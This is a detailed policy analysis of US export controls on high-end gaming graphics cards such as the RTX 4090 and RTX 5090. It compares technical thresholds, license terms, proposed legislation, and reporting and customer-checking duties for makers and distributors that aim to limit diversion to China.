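A memory limit of 24 GB would catch every card in the table except the RTX 5080 and RTX 5060 Ti. It would also catch AMD's RX 7900 XTX, a 2022 gaming card with a TPP of only about 2,000. Makers could comply by installing less memory, but the Chinese workshops that already rebuild cards could add more. Ordinary cards would soon reach the limit too. The RTX 5080 has eight memory chips of 2 GB each. If Nvidia replaced them with the 3 GB chips it uses in its top gaming laptops, the card would have 24 GB and calculate no faster.

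Memory bandwidth is a better measure of how well a card runs AI models, and a workshop probably cannot restore the part of a memory bus that Nvidia has disabled inside the chip. A limit of 1,400 GB/s would catch the RTX 5090 and RTX 5090 D. A limit of 1,000 GB/s would also catch the RTX 5090 D V2 and both RTX 4090 models, but the RTX 5080 is only 4% below that limit.

Bandwidth limits may also need more frequent revision for gaming cards than for data-center GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of data-center GPUs doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, growing less than half as fast as their 16-bit speed. The bandwidth of gaming cards has recently grown faster than their TPP, rising by 78% from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 while TPP rose by 27%.

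A 600 GB/s limit on connections between cards, the level BIS used in 2022, would restrict none of these cards. Nvidia got around that limit by slowing the connections on two data-center chips, the A100 and H100, and selling them in China as the A800 and H800. Lowering the limit to 128 GB/s would restrict any card that makes full use of a modern PC's expansion slot, including the RTX 5080.

A connection limit would work better as a condition for treating a card as a consumer product. A gaming card with a fast link would lose its exemption. Nvidia's RTX 3090 had such a link in 2020, but the RTX 4090 does not, and today's games have no use for one. The condition would barely affect gamers, and it would stop future cards from becoming much better suited to large clusters.

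The 2022 rule also shows the drawback of controlling only cards that exceed several limits at once, since a maker can avoid the controls by reducing whichever specification matters least to its customers. A rule that controls any card exceeding even one limit is harder to evade, but it covers more ordinary cards.

### Naming cards or chips

Officials could list the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 by name. Exporters would have nothing to calculate, and no cheaper card would be controlled by accident. But Nvidia could avoid the controls by selling a slightly different card under a new name.

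A rule that named the chip inside the card would be harder to avoid. Both RTX 4090 models use the AD102 chip, and all three RTX 5090 models use the GB202. Naming these two chips would cover the top five cards in the table but not the other two. To escape the rule, Nvidia would have to design a new chip, which takes far longer than disabling part of an old one. But the rule could also catch some cheaper cards, because makers sometimes build them with partly defective large chips. BIS would also have to add a chip to the rule with each new generation.

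### Keeping the consumer distinction

None of the seven cards is designed or marketed for data centers, so a rule based only on that distinction would control none of them. IAPS nevertheless advised BIS to keep the distinction for now, because it considered technical definitions very difficult to protect against clever redesign and knew of no proposal that was good enough. The table partly supports this view. Several cutoffs would separate the five strongest cards from the other two, but a small redesign or the next generation of ordinary cards could make any of these cutoffs ineffective.

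The distinction also fits the makers' commercial interests. IAPS pointed out that they want companies to buy expensive data-center GPUs, so they have a reason to keep gaming cards less useful for large AI workloads. That incentive could change if gaming cards became the only way to earn money from China's demand for AI chips. It had not changed by 2025, since the V2 is worse for AI than the card it replaced.

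A purely technical definition would be easier for most sellers to apply. A distributor in Dubai can read a data sheet but may not know what the designers intended. Under the distinction, a cooler or an advertisement can also change a card's legal treatment. IAPS itself wanted BIS to eventually replace the distinction with a technical definition.

But BIS could not simply delete the exemption and keep its current thresholds. The RTX 5070, which cost $549 at launch, has a TPP of 1,976 and a density of about 7.5, so it would fall under 3A090.a. For now, BIS should keep the exemption and add more technical conditions to it. The exemption already has a TPP limit of 4,800. BIS could add a limit on connections with little downside, and a limit on memory bandwidth if it wants to restrict running AI models as well as training them.

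IAPS also proposed that BIS assess each new gaming card and deny license exceptions for any it judged highly suitable for large AI workloads. Makers would find it harder to design around an assessment than a numerical threshold, but they would not know the outcome until late in a card's development.

### Thresholds proposed in Congress

Recent bills in Congress would set technical limits in law but leave gaming cards out. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would require chip sellers to give American customers first refusal before exporting to countries of concern. It applies to chips that meet any of these conditions:

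- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s, connection bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s, or a total of at least 1,700 GB/s for the two

Every card in the table except the RTX 5060 Ti meets at least one condition. But the bill excludes all products not designed or marketed for data centers, and unlike 3A090, it sets no TPP ceiling on this exclusion. The bill would therefore not cover the RTX 5090, although existing regulations still would.

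An earlier version, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), called for denying licenses for the most powerful AI chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The White House AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Republican senators to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Cointelegraph's *US Senate passes GAIN Act, prioritizing domestic AI and HPC chip sales* reported that the Senate passed it anyway as part of its annual defense bill. The final defense act for 2026 left it out. The Senate's proposed SAFE CHIPS Act has similar thresholds and also excludes consumer cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act*.

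The proposal closest to becoming law is the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks introduced in April. It repeats the GAIN thresholds and defines a stricter category of "restricted" chips, which includes those with a TPP of 21,000 or more. It excludes consumer products and ordinary CPUs, which would avoid the problem CSET identified.

The Senate's 2027 defense bill included the act by July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on December 3 Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the joint House and Senate package. By December 8 the House text also included it, and Congress seemed likely to pass the package within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip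 Security and Match Acts* (2026).

News reports describe the act as a ban of at least 18 months on sales of "Blackwell-class" chips to China. The RTX 5090 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but the exclusion in the April text would exempt it. If the final text keeps that exclusion, BIS will still decide how to treat gaming cards.

### How often to revise a threshold

BIS would need to review a threshold for gaming cards at least once a year and probably revise it with each generation, which lasts a little over two years. Nvidia announced the RTX 4090 D six weeks after the control on the RTX 4090 took effect. When BIS issued that control, press sources expected further updates at least annually, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS has changed the surrounding rules several times since, but the 4,800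 threshold dates from October 2022.

If TPP rises by 27% per generation for the RTX 5080's successors, as it does for Nvidia's top card, the next card will reach about 4,570 and the one after that about 5,800. The present threshold would then begin to cover this cheaper class of card in the second generation.

Thresholds written into law would be slower to change. Under the GAIN bill, officials could not add new technical measures for 36 months. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make them wait until 24 months after the government sends Congress a national AI strategy. Any change would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee and 30 days of consultation with Congress.

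Automatic indexing, in which the threshold rises each year by a formula, would avoid these delays, but the result depends heavily on the formula. If the 4,800 limit had risen since October 2022 at the same rate as the 16-bit speed of data-center GPUs, it would now be about 36,000, more than twice the TPP of an H200. If it had followed Nvidia's top gaming card instead, it would be about 7,400, and the RTX 5090 would not be controlled. Starting the gaming-card index in November 2023, when the threshold first applied to the RTX 4090, would give about 6,600, just low enough to keep the RTX 5090 controlled.

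An index also cannot account for a new use of old hardware, such as reliable training at 4 bits. Officials can, but they are slow, and their plans may leak. The government's plan to control high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory in data-center GPUs, leaked nearly six months before the controls took effect in December 2024. Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. A scheduled threshold increase would not cause such a rush, because buyers gain by waiting.

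This favors using an index for routine increases and official review for anything stricter. The index should follow the cards that ordinary gamers buy, since its purpose would be to keep those cards out of the control. If a new card turned out to be unusually good for AI, BIS could restrict it by sending the maker a letter, as it did with the H20, without first announcing a new threshold.

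## Choosing the license terms and the destinations

Once a card is controlled, the license terms determine how hard it is to export. A wholesaler may only have to keep a purchase order on file, or may have almost no chance of approval. BIS must also decide which countries the terms apply to, including those that diverted cards pass through on the way to their final users.

### From free export to presumed denial

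The table lists the main options, from the most lenient to the strictest.

| Terms | What the exporter does | Wait | What BIS can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free export | Checks that no restriction on the buyer or use applies | None | Nothing |
| License exception | Checks the exception's conditions and keeps records | None | No single sale in advance, though BIS can withdraw the exception |
| Prior notice | Files a notice, which under NAC covers one end user | Up to 25 days under NAC | Any notice; the exporter must then apply for a license |
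| License with case-by-case review | Applies, with details of the buyer, use and quantity | Usually one to three months | Any application; BIS can also attach conditions |
| License with presumption of denial | Applies, and argues for an unusual approval | As above | Any application, and it refuses by default |

If a license exception requires no notice, BIS learns of most sales only if it later asks to see the seller's records. Most cards are shipped between Asian countries and never appear in an American export filing.

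The number of advance filings depends on whether BIS wants one for each end user or one for each order:

| Terms | Gamer, 1 card | University lab, 96 cards | Distributor, 10,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free export or license exception | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Notice or license for each end user | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| License for each order | 1 | 1 | 1 |

BIS estimates in the Federal Register (2026) that submitting a license application takes 29.7 minutes and filing under a license exception takes 5. That is little work for a university lab, which could probably tolerate even a two-month wait. A shop is unlikely to do the same paperwork and wait weeks to sell one card to a gamer.

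A distributor would need about 830 hours to file 10,000 notices at 5 minutes each. If each notice takes as long as a license application, the total rises to 4,950 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A single license for the whole order would take far less time, so a distributor may prefer a license with a fair chance of approval to a notice procedure that is nominally more lenient.

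### The January 2026 policy for H200-class chips

BIS has recently tried the fourth option in the first table, a license with case-by-case review, for data-center chips. Its January 2026 policy covers exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. To avoid a presumption of denial, the exporter must meet these conditions:

- **Supply.** The exporter reports how many of the chips American customers have received. It must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
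- **Volume.** The computing power of the chips sent to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed 50% of what American customers have received of the same product since it went on sale.
- **Use.** The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no listed entity will buy them or use them remotely.
- **Customer.** The exporter describes the recipient's KYC procedures and physical security, and names any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A recipient that rents out computing power may not pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
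- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory checks a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory chooses the sample and may not have a financial stake in the sale.

Chips made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States first, where they would presumably incur a 25% tariff (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises exporters to allow extra time for the tests. It also notes that a Chinese company cannot get the easier review by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore, because such sales still face a presumption of denial.

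Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, press release). Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubt that officials can enforce the conditions inside China, where a buyer can move chips after import or hide behind a shell company. The test before export is easier to verify, but it measures only what the chip can do and can't show who will use it.

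The RTX 5090 is within the rule's limits, although the rule does not mention consumer GPUs. The card's TPP and memory bandwidth are each less than a third of the permitted maximum, and BIS's definition of bandwidth expressly includes GDDR, the memory gaming cards use. A Chinese distributor could therefore get case-by-case review for an order of RTX 5090s shipped from the United States.

Few cards take that route. A board maker in Taiwan that shipped directly to Shanghai would face a presumption of denial, so it would have to send the cards across the Pacific and back for testing. It might also have to pay the tariff, because the exemption for consumer products seems to be meant for products that stay in the United States. The customer conditions also suit retail sales as badly as NAC does, since nobody can name the users in advance.

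It is also unclear whether a gaming card launched after BIS published the rule would qualify. The rule's summary limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States at that time, but the amended regulation does not repeat this cutoff.

The volume cap would allow many gaming cards into China. If American customers had received 300,000 RTX 5090s, exporters could send 150,000 to China, far more than the 12,000 to 24,000 needed to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. The cap would rise with every sale in the United States, so it would protect American buyers' share of the supply but not limit China's computing power. For the H200, Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the cap would allow just under a million chips.

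A percentage cap is also harder to apply to gaming cards. Nvidia knows how many H200s it has sold, but many board makers sell the RTX 5090. BIS would have to say whether each exporter's limit depends on its own American sales or on all sellers' combined American sales.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader, because it would have required a license to send data-center GPUs almost anywhere. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless presented it as a way to streamline licensing for large and small orders. Exceptions would have covered most ordinary trade, and the terms would have depended on which of three groups a country belonged to.

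| Country group | Data-center GPUs | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan | License exception, once the buyer certifies how it will use the chips | Exception ACA, without notice |
| Most other countries, such as Singapore, Brazil and Poland | Exception for small quantities; larger orders need a license, within a national limit | Exception ACA, without notice |
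| Countries of concern | License with presumption of denial | Exception NAC for a named end user; a license for a distributor |

The exception for small quantities, called Low Processing Performance (LPP), allowed each recipient in the first two groups 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,699 H200s. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), this was well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the recipient had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to notify BIS before sending a shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more.

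Above that limit, BIS would have presumed approval until a country in the middle group had received 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put this at roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. A government could double its country's allowance by giving the United States security assurances. Data-center operators could also get more chips if they met security standards and obtained approved status.

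The rule barely affected the gaming trade outside the countries of concern, because it extended ACA to nearly the whole world for chips not designed or marketed for data centers. A distributor in Singapore could have bought 10,000 RTX 5090s without a notice, a certificate or a limit, provided it was not from a country of concern and no other restriction applied. That distributor may need a license now, so the November 2026 rule could be stricter on gaming cards in Singapore than the rule it replaced.

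For shipments to China, the Diffusion Rule added questions to the NAC notice. The exporter had to state the card's memory bandwidth, whether the cards would go into a computing cluster, how powerful the cluster would be and who would use it. It also had to list the approvals the same end user had received in the past 12 months. These answers would help officials distinguish an animation studio from an AI developer that was building a cluster through a series of small orders. BIS could ask these questions now without adding a license requirement.

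None of this was tested in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Industry and several allied governments had objected to the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, so for 18 months exporters had to work out which parts of the published regulations still mattered.

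### Refusing exceptions to certain buyers and cards

IAPS proposed that BIS refuse license exceptions to listed entities and to organizations closely associated with them through ownership or partnerships. Refusing them to listed entities would change little, because NAC and ACA already leave most restrictions on those entities in place. Affiliates are a bigger gap. In September 2025 BIS extended restrictions on listed entities to companies at least half owned by them, but in November 2025 it suspended this change for a year. IAPS's proposal is broader, since a partnership could disqualify a buyer that no listed entity owns.

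An exporter can usually look up a company's owners, but no register shows which university labs work with a listed weapons institute. Under NAC, BIS sees the end user's name and can judge whether a lab has such ties, but under ACA thousands of sellers would have to decide, and they would reach different answers. BIS would do better to publish the names of the affiliates it is worried about.

If BIS also followed IAPS's advice on cards suited to large AI workloads and refused exceptions for the RTX 5090's successor, little would change for distributors in China, who already need a license. Distributors in places such as Dubai and Hanoi would be affected most, because they would lose ACA and need a license for each order. The effect there would depend on how BIS reviewed the applications. With case-by-case review, officials could examine each distributor and approve the reliable ones. A presumption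 of denial would prevent most gamers in those countries from buying the card.

### Small quantities and the splitting problem

An exemption for small quantities would spare most lawful buyers, but a large buyer can divide its order among several recipients. LPP addressed part of this problem by counting what a recipient got from all exporters toward its limit. BIS also made some chips ineligible for an older exception for low-value shipments, so that exporters could not use it to get around the new limits. But a buyer could still set up several companies, each with its own allowance.

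The LPP allowance works out to 4,012 RTX 5090s per company per year, so a buyer with three front companies could collect 12,000 cards in a year. If the allowance were a tenth as large, the buyer would need 30 companies. If each company cost $5,000 to set up, that would add less than 0.2% to the bill at October's price of roughly $7,000 a card.

Tang and Tran describe the same problem in cloud computing. If a customer can split a job across about ten clusters, officials have to set the threshold about ten times lower to catch it, and monitoring then starts to affect researchers and startups. Some of the specialists Tang and Tran consulted thought most ordinary users would still stay well below any sensible threshold.

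The threshold can be lowered further for gaming cards, because a gamer needs only one. An exemption for one card per person would force the buyer to recruit 12,000 people. Paying each of them $500 would add only 7% to the cost, but that many recruits would be hard to organize and keep quiet. However, such a low limit would require sellers to identify every customer and compare records with one another. It also wouldn't stop someone who needs only 24 cards, enough to run a model like Kimi K2.

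Distributors need separate treatment under any of these limits. An order of 10,000 RTX 5090s totals 67 million TPP, two and a half times the LPP allowance, even if each card goes to a different gamer. A limit on each recipient would block that order or push the distributor to split it, as a smuggler would.

Unlike a percentage of American sales, a fixed national limit restricts how much computing power a country can accumulate. But it makes lawful buyers compete for the same allowance, which can run out before a hospital or university applies. The Diffusion Rule's limit of 790 million TPP equals about 118,000 RTX 5090s. If gaming cards had counted towards it, a country whose gamers bought 40,000 a year would have used it up in three years, leaving nothing for data centers.

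### Licenses for transit countries

Re-exporting a card from Singapore to China already requires a license or an exception, but a smuggler will not ask for one. Requiring a license for the initial shipment to Singapore lets BIS question the exporter or distributor before the cards arrive there. These firms usually have more to lose than the smuggler, and they know how many cards the buyer has ordered before.

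Smugglers can respond by using another country. The firms that supplied Russia with Nvidia products were based in countries as different as Thailand and Serbia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a similar reason for making the Diffusion Rule worldwide, citing public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled countries. The November 2026 rule names only five countries, but in it BIS warned that any country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements.

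A short list of destinations focuses officials on places where diversion is already known, but they fall behind when smugglers move to new hubs. A worldwide license requirement avoids that delay, but it would overwhelm BIS unless an exception covered most sales. For gaming cards, the exception could apply everywhere outside the countries of concern, with prior notice required only for large orders. LPP's notice threshold of 3.2 million TPP, or 478 RTX 5090s, would be a reasonable starting point. A university lab buying 96 cards would not have to file a notice, while a distributor buying 10,000 would file one.

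### What BIS can process

The EAR normally give BIS 90 days to decide a license application or refer it to the president. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review applications too, and time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant doesn't count toward the 90 days. In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS handled about 38,000 applications for all kinds of goods and took 38 days on average, Reuters reported in August 2025. By the time of that report, thousands had stalled, and an official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years.

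IAPS had already called BIS understaffed and dependent on outdated tools. It urged Congress to approve the agency's $223 million request for fiscal 2025, up from $191 million.

BIS's paperwork estimates are a poor guide to the burden of a new license requirement. The agency estimated that the 100 extra applications a year it expected under the January 2026 policy would take 28.3 hours in total, but its own figure of 29.7 minutes per application implies 49.5 hours. Both totals exclude most of the work, since an exporter must also collect sales data, question its customer about security and hire a laboratory. They also exclude the time officials spend on reviews.

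If BIS required a separate license for each gamer, one distributor's order of 10,000 cards would generate 10,000 applications, equal to 26% of the number BIS handled in fiscal 2023. Reviewing them would take five officials a year, even at one hour each. Long delays would hurt lawful sellers most, because smugglers don't apply for licenses.

Reviewing large orders is far more manageable. Suppose makers shipped 900,000 RTX 5090s in a year and sent two thirds of them abroad in orders of about 1,000 cards. BIS would receive 600 filings, less than 2% of its fiscal 2023 workload. Even if each card crossed three borders, BIS would receive only 1,800. Officials could use the filings to see which distributors were ordering more cards than local gamers could plausibly buy.

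## Reporting and know-your-customer duties for makers and distributors

Makers and distributors hold most of the information that could reveal diversion of gaming cards, and US rules require them to share little of it. BIS could require regular reports, which would let officials compare sellers and countries. It could also require sellers to check their customers, which can stop a suspicious sale before the cards ship.

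### What different reports would reveal

| Report | Who holds the data | Pattern it could reveal | What it misses after resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic sales reports | Chip designers and board makers | A country or distributor taking far more cards than local gamers are likely to buy | Everything after the sale to the distributor |
| Bulk-order reports | Distributors, and retailers that fill large orders | One buyer collecting cards from several sellers | Cards the buyer passes on, and orders split to stay under the reporting size |
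| Serial-number records | Board makers and distributors | Which customer first bought the cards that turn up in a country of concern | Later owners, and chips moved to other boards |
| Notice of resale | The business that resells the cards | Quick resale of cards bought for the buyer's own use | Resale by anyone who doesn't file |

Periodic reports would be the easiest to introduce, because the makers are few and already count what they ship. If they shipped 900,000 RTX 5090s in a year and a country had about 1% of world demand, officials would expect 9,000 cards to go there, so 30,000 would be worth investigating. The same 21,000 extra cards would be much harder to notice in a country that normally takes 300,000, because they would add only 7%, and the market often moves by more than that in a single quarter. Periodic reports can therefore reveal diversion through a small trading hub but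 not from a large market such as the United States.

Bulk-order reports show who is buying, which lets BIS add up a buyer's orders across distributors. If a company orders 400 cards from each of six distributors, no distributor sees anything unusual, but BIS would see 2,400 cards going to one buyer. This works only if the reports identify buyers in a way that officials can match, such as by company registration number, and if the buyer hasn't ordered through six different companies.

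Serial numbers help investigators trace cards after they have been diverted. Board makers already number their cards for warranty claims, so a distributor would only have to scan the boxes and store the numbers with the customer's account. When cards turn up in China, BIS could ask the board maker which distributor received them, then ask the distributor who bought them. One card proves little, since its first owner may have sold it honestly, but sixty cards from one account would be hard to explain. Chinese workshops that move chips to new boards would get around a record of the card's label alone. Nvidia's software can read an identifier from the GPU itself, and recording that number too would make tracing harder to defeat.

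Requiring notice of resale makes sense only for businesses, because millions of gamers sell used cards and few would hear of the duty. A company that smuggles cards wouldn't file either, but BIS could then penalize it for not filing, without having to prove that it knew where the cards were going. It would be best to start with cards delivered to China under license exception NAC, because their first buyers can currently resell them without telling BIS.

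### Existing reports to build on

Exporters already file an electronic record for most commercial shipments that leave the United States. Each record lists the recipient, quantity, value and classification, and whether the recipient is a reseller or a direct consumer. The filings do not include serial numbers for graphics cards, although exporters of used cars must give each vehicle's identification number. They also do not cover the many cards that never pass through the United States.

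In November 2026, BIS introduced reports as a condition of license-free sales to US-headquartered companies in the five newly restricted countries. The exporter, reexporter or transferor must file them, as Morrison Foerster explains, so the duty can apply to a foreign distributor as well as an American one. BIS could offer similar terms to distributors of gaming cards. Those that report their large customers each quarter could keep using ACA, the license exception that requires no notice, and the others would need a license.

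Companies that fabricate and package advanced chips have a comparable duty. BIS published a rule for them in January 2025 that includes reporting requirements, a know-your-customer vetting form, and lists of approved chip designers and packaging firms, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. A list of approved distributors would work in much the same way. Sales to a listed distributor would need no extra paperwork, and BIS could remove a firm that ignored obvious diversion.

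Past reporting duties had two weaknesses that a new one could avoid. In the 1990s some computer exporters named a reseller as the end user, so a form for gaming cards should include an explicit question about whether the buyer will use or resell them. There is little public evidence that the twice-yearly sales reports on encryption products helped, so a time limit on the new duty would force officials to show that they use the data. The volume of filings should be manageable, since a hundred distributors filing quarterly would send BIS 400 reports a year, about 1% of the number of license applications it handled in fiscal 2023.

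### Checking a customer, step by step

Suppose a new customer in Dubai asks a distributor for 600 RTX 5090s, worth about $4.2 million at October 2026 prices, and says it runs gaming cafés. The steps below combine BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 13, 2025) with the older, more general advice in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*.

1. **Identify the buyer.** The distributor asks for the company's full name, address, website, line of business and, since the customer is new, a copy of its business license. It also checks when the company was formed. A date soon after October 2022, when the chip controls began, calls for closer scrutiny. In one American smuggling case, the defendants' company was only 20 days younger than the license requirement it allegedly evaded.
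2. **Trace the owners.** The distributor finds out where the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. If either is in China, the distributor cannot use ACA, even though the cards are going to Dubai.
3. **Check the lists.** The distributor searches the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the US government's lists of restricted parties. It searches for the address as well as the name, because a new company may share an office with a listed one.
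4. **Ask about the end use.** BIS suggests asking whether the customer will use the goods, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power, and where it will install them. At 40 seats per café, 600 cards would equip 15 cafés. If the customer's website shows two, the explanation does not fit the order.
5. **Look for other warning signs.** Examples include a freight company named as the final destination, an evasive answer about reexport, or payment from a company that has no part in the deal.
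6. **Resolve the doubts, refuse or escalate.** The distributor asks for an explanation, such as leases for 13 cafés that will open next year, and then looks at all the evidence again. If it is still concerned, it should refuse the order or send the facts to BIS, normally as a license application, and wait.
7. **Keep records.** The EAR generally require firms to keep export records for five years. The file should include the customer's signed certification, the answers to the distributor's questions and, ideally, the cards' serial numbers.

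Ownership is often the hardest thing to check about a customer. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated the headquarters rule in May 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised exporters to identify the customer's parent company before shipment. Another firm, Holland & Knight (2026), gave resellers similar advice. The November 2026 BIS rule goes further for chip exporters and data centers by requiring "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a country of concern. A distributor may have to trace ownership through several holding companies, some in places that do not publish shareholders' names.

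The suspended rule on companies at least half owned by listed entities may also be in force again. It requires a seller that knows a company has a listed owner to determine the size of that owner's stake. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026 unless BIS extended it. A cautious distributor would check these stakes even if the rule is still suspended.

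Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises data-center operators to write audit rights and a duty to cooperate with end-use checks into their contracts. It adds that no single measure is enough in every case, and that omitting one does not make a compliance program worthless. These terms would be useful for a distributor's largest accounts, but a small computer shop could reasonably refuse to let a supplier audit its customers.

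### How the warning signs fit the gaming trade

The May 2025 BIS guidance lists 11 warning signs, which it calls "red flags". They apply to the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 because both cards meet the definition in 3A090.a. Several would fit almost every customer in the gaming trade.

One flag is that the customer never received chips of this class before October 2022. The RTX 4090, the first gaming card to exceed the TPP threshold of 4,800, went on sale that month, so a shop that sells only gaming cards could not have bought a controlled one earlier. Another flag is an unknown installation address, which is normal when a distributor sells to shops. A third applies to buyers in many countries where these chips require a license, such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, so a distributor in Dubai would have to resolve it for every local customer.

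Other BIS red flags suit gaming cards well. They include a customer with a residential address whose order is too large for personal use, a company with little or no online presence, and a mail center or logistics firm that orders large quantities of chips. A distributor can check most of these in a few minutes.

The flags for data centers would catch large sites but miss many that use gaming cards. BIS advises extra scrutiny when a facility can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. The 12,000 RTX 5090s that could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 draw 6.9 megawatts. Other server hardware would add to that, but an operator could keep each building under 10 megawatts by splitting the cards between two. A buyer who only wants to run trained models needs far less power in any one place.

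BIS could publish a separate list of red flags for gaming cards. An ordinary shop sells a range of models, so distributors would have reason to question a new account that orders only RTX 5090s. They would also have reason to question a customer who wants cards without retail boxes or warranties, or a shop that suddenly orders many times its usual number. The list would cost little and would spare distributors from explaining red flags that are irrelevant to their trade.

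Officials also warn companies about particular customers. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes "supplier list letters", in which BIS names foreign firms that are on no public list but have supplied buyers or destinations of concern. In a "red flag letter", BIS tells a seller that one of its own customers may have illegally reexported the same kind of product, according to JD Supra's *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk*. In a "Project Guardian" request, BIS asks companies to watch for certain orders, refuse or at least suspend them, and call an agent.

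These letters could be very useful in the gaming trade, where a distributor in Hanoi has no other way to learn that a customer has caused trouble in Bangkok. But each letter reaches only the companies BIS chooses, so the customer can try a distributor that did not receive one. The letters also would not stop a firm that makes one delivery and disappears, as many of Russia's suppliers did.

### What counts as knowledge

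Several restrictions depend on what the seller knows, and awareness that something is highly probable counts as knowledge. Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. They can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the company. If a buyer tells a salesperson that the cards will end up in Shenzhen, the distributor can't defend itself by saying that its compliance officer didn't know.

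A seller with no red flags has no general duty to investigate. It can rely on what the customer tells it, unless the EAR expressly require a check. BIS forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff not to discuss the final destination, but a distributor that has never asked its customers about their plans has not necessarily broken this rule. The May 2025 guidance recommends that sellers ask many more questions, especially of new customers outside the closest US partners. Most of these recommendations are not binding, and BIS would need to change the regulations or the terms of the license exceptions to make them all so.

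Former BIS official Thea Kendler told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the agency's penalties involve strict liability, so it can also penalize a company that did not know it was breaking the rules. If a distributor sends RTX 5090s to a Dubai company under ACA and later learns that the company's parent is in Shenzhen, the distributor probably broke the rules even if the buyer lied, because the export did not qualify for ACA. If the Dubai company really is local but secretly ships the cards to China, the distributor's own export was probably lawful, and officials would have to show that the distributor knew about the plan in order to penalize it.

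The law firm Hughes Hubbard saw BIS's May 2025 publications as groundwork for more enforcement based on a seller's awareness of a "high probability" of a violation. Each published warning makes it harder for a seller to argue that it did not recognize an order as suspicious. The effect will be weaker for gaming cards if most of the published warning signs also describe honest customers.

### Which seller should check, and from what order size

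IAPS proposes making license exceptions conditional on stronger due diligence. Nvidia would then have to do more than avoid known violations to keep exporting its gaming cards without individual licenses. Exporters would have to refuse a distributor if there were a reasonable likelihood that its cards would end up in a data center, which is a lower bar than the legal standard of high probability. They would therefore turn away more distributors, including some that had done nothing wrong.

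The proposal makes good use of Nvidia's position, because Nvidia could contractually require its board makers to sell only to distributors that check their customers and record serial numbers. BIS would deal with a handful of companies, and losing an exception that covers most sales would probably matter more to Nvidia than a fine.

Nvidia is too far removed from the buyers to check them itself. Distributors should have the detailed KYC duty because they hold the accounts and see each shop's order history. Makers should be responsible for choosing and auditing the distributors. Retailers could have a simpler duty to ask questions when one customer wants an unusual number of cards. BIS could include foreign distributors without a new law, since the EAR can already cover their sales.

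Makers may protect themselves by dropping small distributors in countries with a poor reputation. A published standard would reduce this risk, because a maker could then show that its distributor had followed the required steps even if some cards were diverted.

A size threshold would keep individual gamers out of the system. The table shows how many buyers a smuggler would need to collect 12,000 cards over 12 months if each stayed just below the threshold for that period.

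| Checks begin at | Buyers needed to avoid them | Lawful buyers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cards | 12,000 | Anyone who buys a second card |
| 10 cards | 1,334 | Small system builders and studios |
| 50 cards | 245 | University labs, gaming cafés and most busy shops |
| 478 cards | 26 | Large shops, system builders and distributors |

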